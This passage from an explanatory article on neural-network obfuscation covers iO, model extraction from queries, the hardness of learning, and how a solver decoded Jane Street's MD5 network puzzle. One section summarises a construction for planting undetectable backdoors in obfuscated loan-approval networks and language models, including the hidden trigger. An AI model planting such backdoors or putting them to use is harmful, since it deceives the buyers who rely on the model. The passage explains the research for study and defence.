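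The two programs can be combined into one, with an extra input bit to choose between them. This is enough for the proof when programs accept inputs of any length. Circuits have fixed-size inputs, so the obfuscated C might be too large to fit into D, and the proof needs an extra cryptographic construction.

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and it doesn't rule out an ideal obfuscator for some useful class of programs. But limiting the class to shallow networks wouldn't be enough. Under common assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, the proof also covers constant-depth circuits whose gates, like simple neurons, add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

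### Anything queries reveal stays exposed

Even where ideal obfuscation is possible, it can't protect a model from attacks that need only its outputs. An attacker with an obfuscated copy of the two-neuron network can search for bends in the output, as described earlier, and recover an equivalent network. The obfuscation would hide only the order and scale of the neurons.

Barak and colleagues point out that a function is trivial to obfuscate if someone can learn it exactly from queries. The obfuscator sends the queries, builds a program from the answers and publishes it. The program can't contain anything that queries don't reveal. For the two-neuron network, the result could be a plain list of the weights that the attack recovers. That list would meet the definition of ideal obfuscation and give a thief everything needed to run the network.

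An owner who distributes an obfuscated model also loses control over the number of queries. If the copy answers a million queries per second, an attacker could send the 2.1 billion needed for the label-only attack on LeNet-5 in 35 minutes, unseen by the owner. Before obfuscating the program, the owner could make it round its outputs or return only a label. But a program that runs entirely on the attacker's computer can't enforce a limit on queries, because the attacker can restart it from a saved copy.

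In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) see a commercial advantage in obfuscation, since customers would run the model on their own hardware and the company wouldn't have to pay for the computing. They add that obfuscation doesn't stop attacks that extract private information about the training data from the model's outputs.

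### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, an iO obfuscator must turn them into programs that no efficient attacker can tell apart.

For example, after iO, nobody could tell whether the owner had started from the original two-neuron network or from the equivalent version with the first neuron's incoming weights doubled. iO would hide the stored weights to that extent, but an equivalent network might still be easy to find.

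In fact, for some families of networks, a method that leaves all the weights readable satisfies the definition. Suppose an obfuscator divides each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the size of its first weight, multiplies the outgoing weight by the same amount, and then sorts the neurons by their second weight. The original and the doubled version both become:

- first neuron: weights (1, −0.5), bias 0.25, outgoing weight 6
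- second neuron: weights (1, 3), bias −1, outgoing weight −2

If the arithmetic is exact and the networks in the family are ambiguous only in order and scale, all equivalent networks give identical results. They are impossible to tell apart, as indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) requires, but a thief can still read a working set of weights.

An obfuscator that works for all circuits has to hide more, because the same function can be written in many other ways. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, proved that efficient iO hides as much as any other obfuscation at a similar program size. Anything an attacker can efficiently learn from the obfuscated program, they could also learn from every other program of similar size that computes the same function. If even one such program conceals the weights, the iO version does too. But Goldwasser and Rothblum stress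 that this gives no absolute guarantee that any particular information is hidden, so a model's owner would not know whether the weights were safe.

### Assumptions and cost

For years, every proposed iO scheme relied on a new mathematical assumption invented for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of these assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, first published as a preprint and then at a conference in 2021, gave a construction that needs only four assumptions, all of which cryptographers had already studied for other uses:

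- **Learning with Errors (LWE):** the noisy, wrap-around equations described earlier are hard to solve.
- **Learning Parity with Noise:** the same kind of problem is hard when most of the equations are exact and a few contain large random errors.
- **Simple pseudorandom generators:** a function can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even if each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
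- **SXDH:** in certain mathematical groups, someone who sees g^x and g^y can't tell g^(xy) from a random element.

The proof requires these problems to be hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. A large quantum computer would break the last assumption. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main open question in the field is whether quantum-resistant iO exists. Current candidates for it use lattices, the area of mathematics behind LWE, but they need new assumptions, and researchers have already broken many of these.

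The construction proves that iO is possible under these assumptions, but it isn't practical. According to Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), simple calculations would take several days and require enormous programs. Later work has made iO more efficient, but the podcast Zero Knowledge, which interviewed one of the teams trying to build it, still described it as far from practical.

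That team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, shows how small the current targets are. One of its goals for 2026 is to obfuscate programs that take at least 64 bits of input. PSE planned either to demonstrate this in the third quarter or to estimate the hardware needed. The two-neuron network's input would fit within 64 bits, since its two 16-bit values total 32 bits. A digit-recognition network that reads 784 pixels of 8 bits each takes 6,272 bits of input and needs much longer calculations.

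### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated network

If iO became practical, it could also make models more dangerous to buy. Kalavasis and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a consultancy to build a network for approving loans. A dishonest consultancy could add a backdoor that approves any application with certain tiny changes, and then sell those changes to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications don't trigger it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that inspecting the weights wouldn't help either if the consultancy had obfuscated the network with iO.

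The obfuscation procedure first converts the network into a logic circuit that takes inputs with a fixed number of bits. It then applies indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to the circuit and converts the result back into a network, with a small approximation error. A dishonest seller adds a backdoor just before applying iO.

The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator that turns a short seed into a longer number, for example 128 bits into 256. The seller picks a secret seed and stores only the number it produces. The network reads a candidate seed from the least significant bits of each application, runs the generator on it and compares the result with the stored number. If they match, it approves the loan. Putting the seed in those bits changes the applicant's salary and other details very little.

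The proof that the bank can't detect this compares three networks, padded to the same size:

1. The first is the honest network.
2. The second also has the check, but its stored number is truly random. There are 2^256 possible numbers and only 2^128 seeds, so there is almost certainly no seed that produces the stored one. The check then never succeeds, and the second network computes the same function as the first. Because of iO, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart.
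3. The third is the dishonest network, whose stored number came from the secret seed. An efficient inspector can't distinguish that number from a random one, so they can't tell the third network from the second, or therefore from the first.

With the check alone, anyone who saw one altered application could copy its seed into another. The full design therefore also requires the rest of the application to carry a digital signature that only the seller can produce.

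Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models by hiding the trigger in the prompt, for example as a pattern of typing errors. They assume a suitable way to hide messages in text exists, and they don't provide the signature protection for this version.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The bank could defend itself without finding the backdoor, by adding a little noise to every application to destroy the seed. Similarly, a language model's operator could have another model correct the typing errors. They expect that a seller could modify the attack to survive such defences, but they don't show how. The proof also assumes that the bank accepts an obfuscated network. If the bank insisted on the original weights, the seller would have to hide the backdoor in some other way.

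### Networks that nobody can copy from queries

Ideal obfuscation can't hide what queries reveal, so it would be useful only for networks that are hard to learn from queries. Such networks exist if standard cryptographic assumptions are true, because neural networks can compute anything a logic circuit can. For bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, which is logical AND. Subtracting twice that value from a + b gives XOR, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. A designer can combine enough of these neurons to make a network that computes a cipher, with the secret key stored in its weights.

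*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to prove a limit on all query attacks. The theorem covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and size polynomial in the number of inputs. The attacker may query the network at any point and only has to produce a copy whose average squared error is below a small constant on normally distributed inputs. No polynomial-time method can do this for every such network if either LWE or decisional Diffie–Hellman, an assumption closely related to SXDH, is true.

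The proof uses pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If an attacker could use queries to build a good copy of a network that computes such a function, the copy would predict outputs the attacker had never seen. No copy could predict truly random outputs, so the attacker could tell the function from a random one, which the assumption of pseudorandomness rules out.

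The hard part is converting the network's real-number inputs into the bits that pseudorandom functions take. Chen and colleagues treat positive inputs as 1 and the rest as 0. A ReLU network's output can't jump at zero, so the network needs a gradual transition there, and a query inside the transition might leak information. They therefore make the network output zero whenever an input is too close to zero.

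An attacker who can choose queries can efficiently learn a ReLU network with one hidden layer, but it is not known how many layers would make this infeasible. If the attacker sees only random examples, two hidden layers are enough to make learning infeasible, under a related assumption called Learning with Rounding.

These theorems don't show that trained networks are hard to copy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about a similar result for threshold networks, which shows only that they can encode cryptographically hard problems if nothing is assumed about the data. A designer can choose weights that make a network compute a cipher, but ordinary training on the cipher's inputs and outputs wouldn't find those weights. A network that has learned to recognise digits must have learned patterns in its training examples, and someone with similar examples can usually train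 a surrogate. Recovering an equivalent network may still be difficult, but the attacks described earlier have succeeded on small trained networks.

### The Jane Street puzzle

Someone who has all the weights of an unobfuscated network may still learn little from them. The trading firm Jane Street published such a network as a puzzle and asked solvers to work out what it did. The network takes a short text and returns a number. It returns 0 for the supplied example, "vegetable dog", and for almost every other input.

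A university student named Alex began with the last two layers, as the puzzle suggested. All the weights were whole numbers, so someone had evidently built the network by hand. The last two layers compared 16 numbers, each one byte long, with 16 fixed values. For a number v and a fixed value x, they calculated

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

This is 1 if v equals x and 0 for every other whole number. For example, if v is one larger than x, it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. The final neuron added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it gave 1 only if all 16 values matched. Alex now knew what the earlier layers had to produce, but not which text would make them do so.

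He first tried to make a computer search for the text. He rewrote the network as an integer program, a set of equations and inequalities over whole numbers, with an extra variable for each ReLU to record whether it was on. The solver ran without finishing. He then simplified the network by removing the many neurons that only copied a value from the layer before, merging neurons that had identical inputs, and removing ReLUs that could never receive a negative number. This cut the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

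Next, he calculated the largest value each neuron could reach. Many could only be 0 or 1, so he switched to a SAT solver, which searches for true/false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver reduced the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day, then made no further progress.

Alex reasoned that a puzzle designer would have chosen a function hard to run backwards. A plot of the layer widths showed a pattern 48 layers long that repeated exactly 32 times. He asked ChatGPT about common hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short, random-looking number, and learned that many of them work in 32 blocks. He ran the network on his own texts and compared the numbers entering the final check with the output of several hash functions. The numbers matched the output of MD5, a widely known hash function with a 16-byte output.

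Alex had identified the algorithm through tests, without tracing every neuron or proving that the network always computed MD5. The network gave the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex spent two days matching neurons to the variables in MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the text's length incorrectly. The designers hadn't known about the mistake. By then he understood the network well enough to write a version of MD5 that reproduced its errors, but this didn't help him find the text.

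Alex got the hash of the missing text from the values in the final check, but there is no known practical way to calculate a text from its MD5 hash, so he had to guess texts, hash them and compare the results. The designers had left hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. He had already tried a list of the 10,000 most common words, which gives 100 million pairs, without success, but he found the answer with a longer list.

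Alex could use the weights from the start to copy the network and run it on any text. Identifying the algorithm took him days, and he could then test guesses with an ordinary MD5 program instead of a network with about 2,500 layers. Neither the weights nor knowledge of the algorithm was enough to invert the function. If the designers had used a long random string instead of two words, he could have understood every neuron and still never have found the string.

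The Jane Street network resembles the program C in the impossibility proof, which returns zero unless it receives a secret password. Cryptographers can obfuscate simple password checks like this. Goldwasser and Rothblum describe a method that stores only a hash of the password and compares it with the hash of each input, as the network does. The security proof assumes that the hash is a truly random function, which MD5 is not. No obfuscation can protect a password that an attacker can guess.
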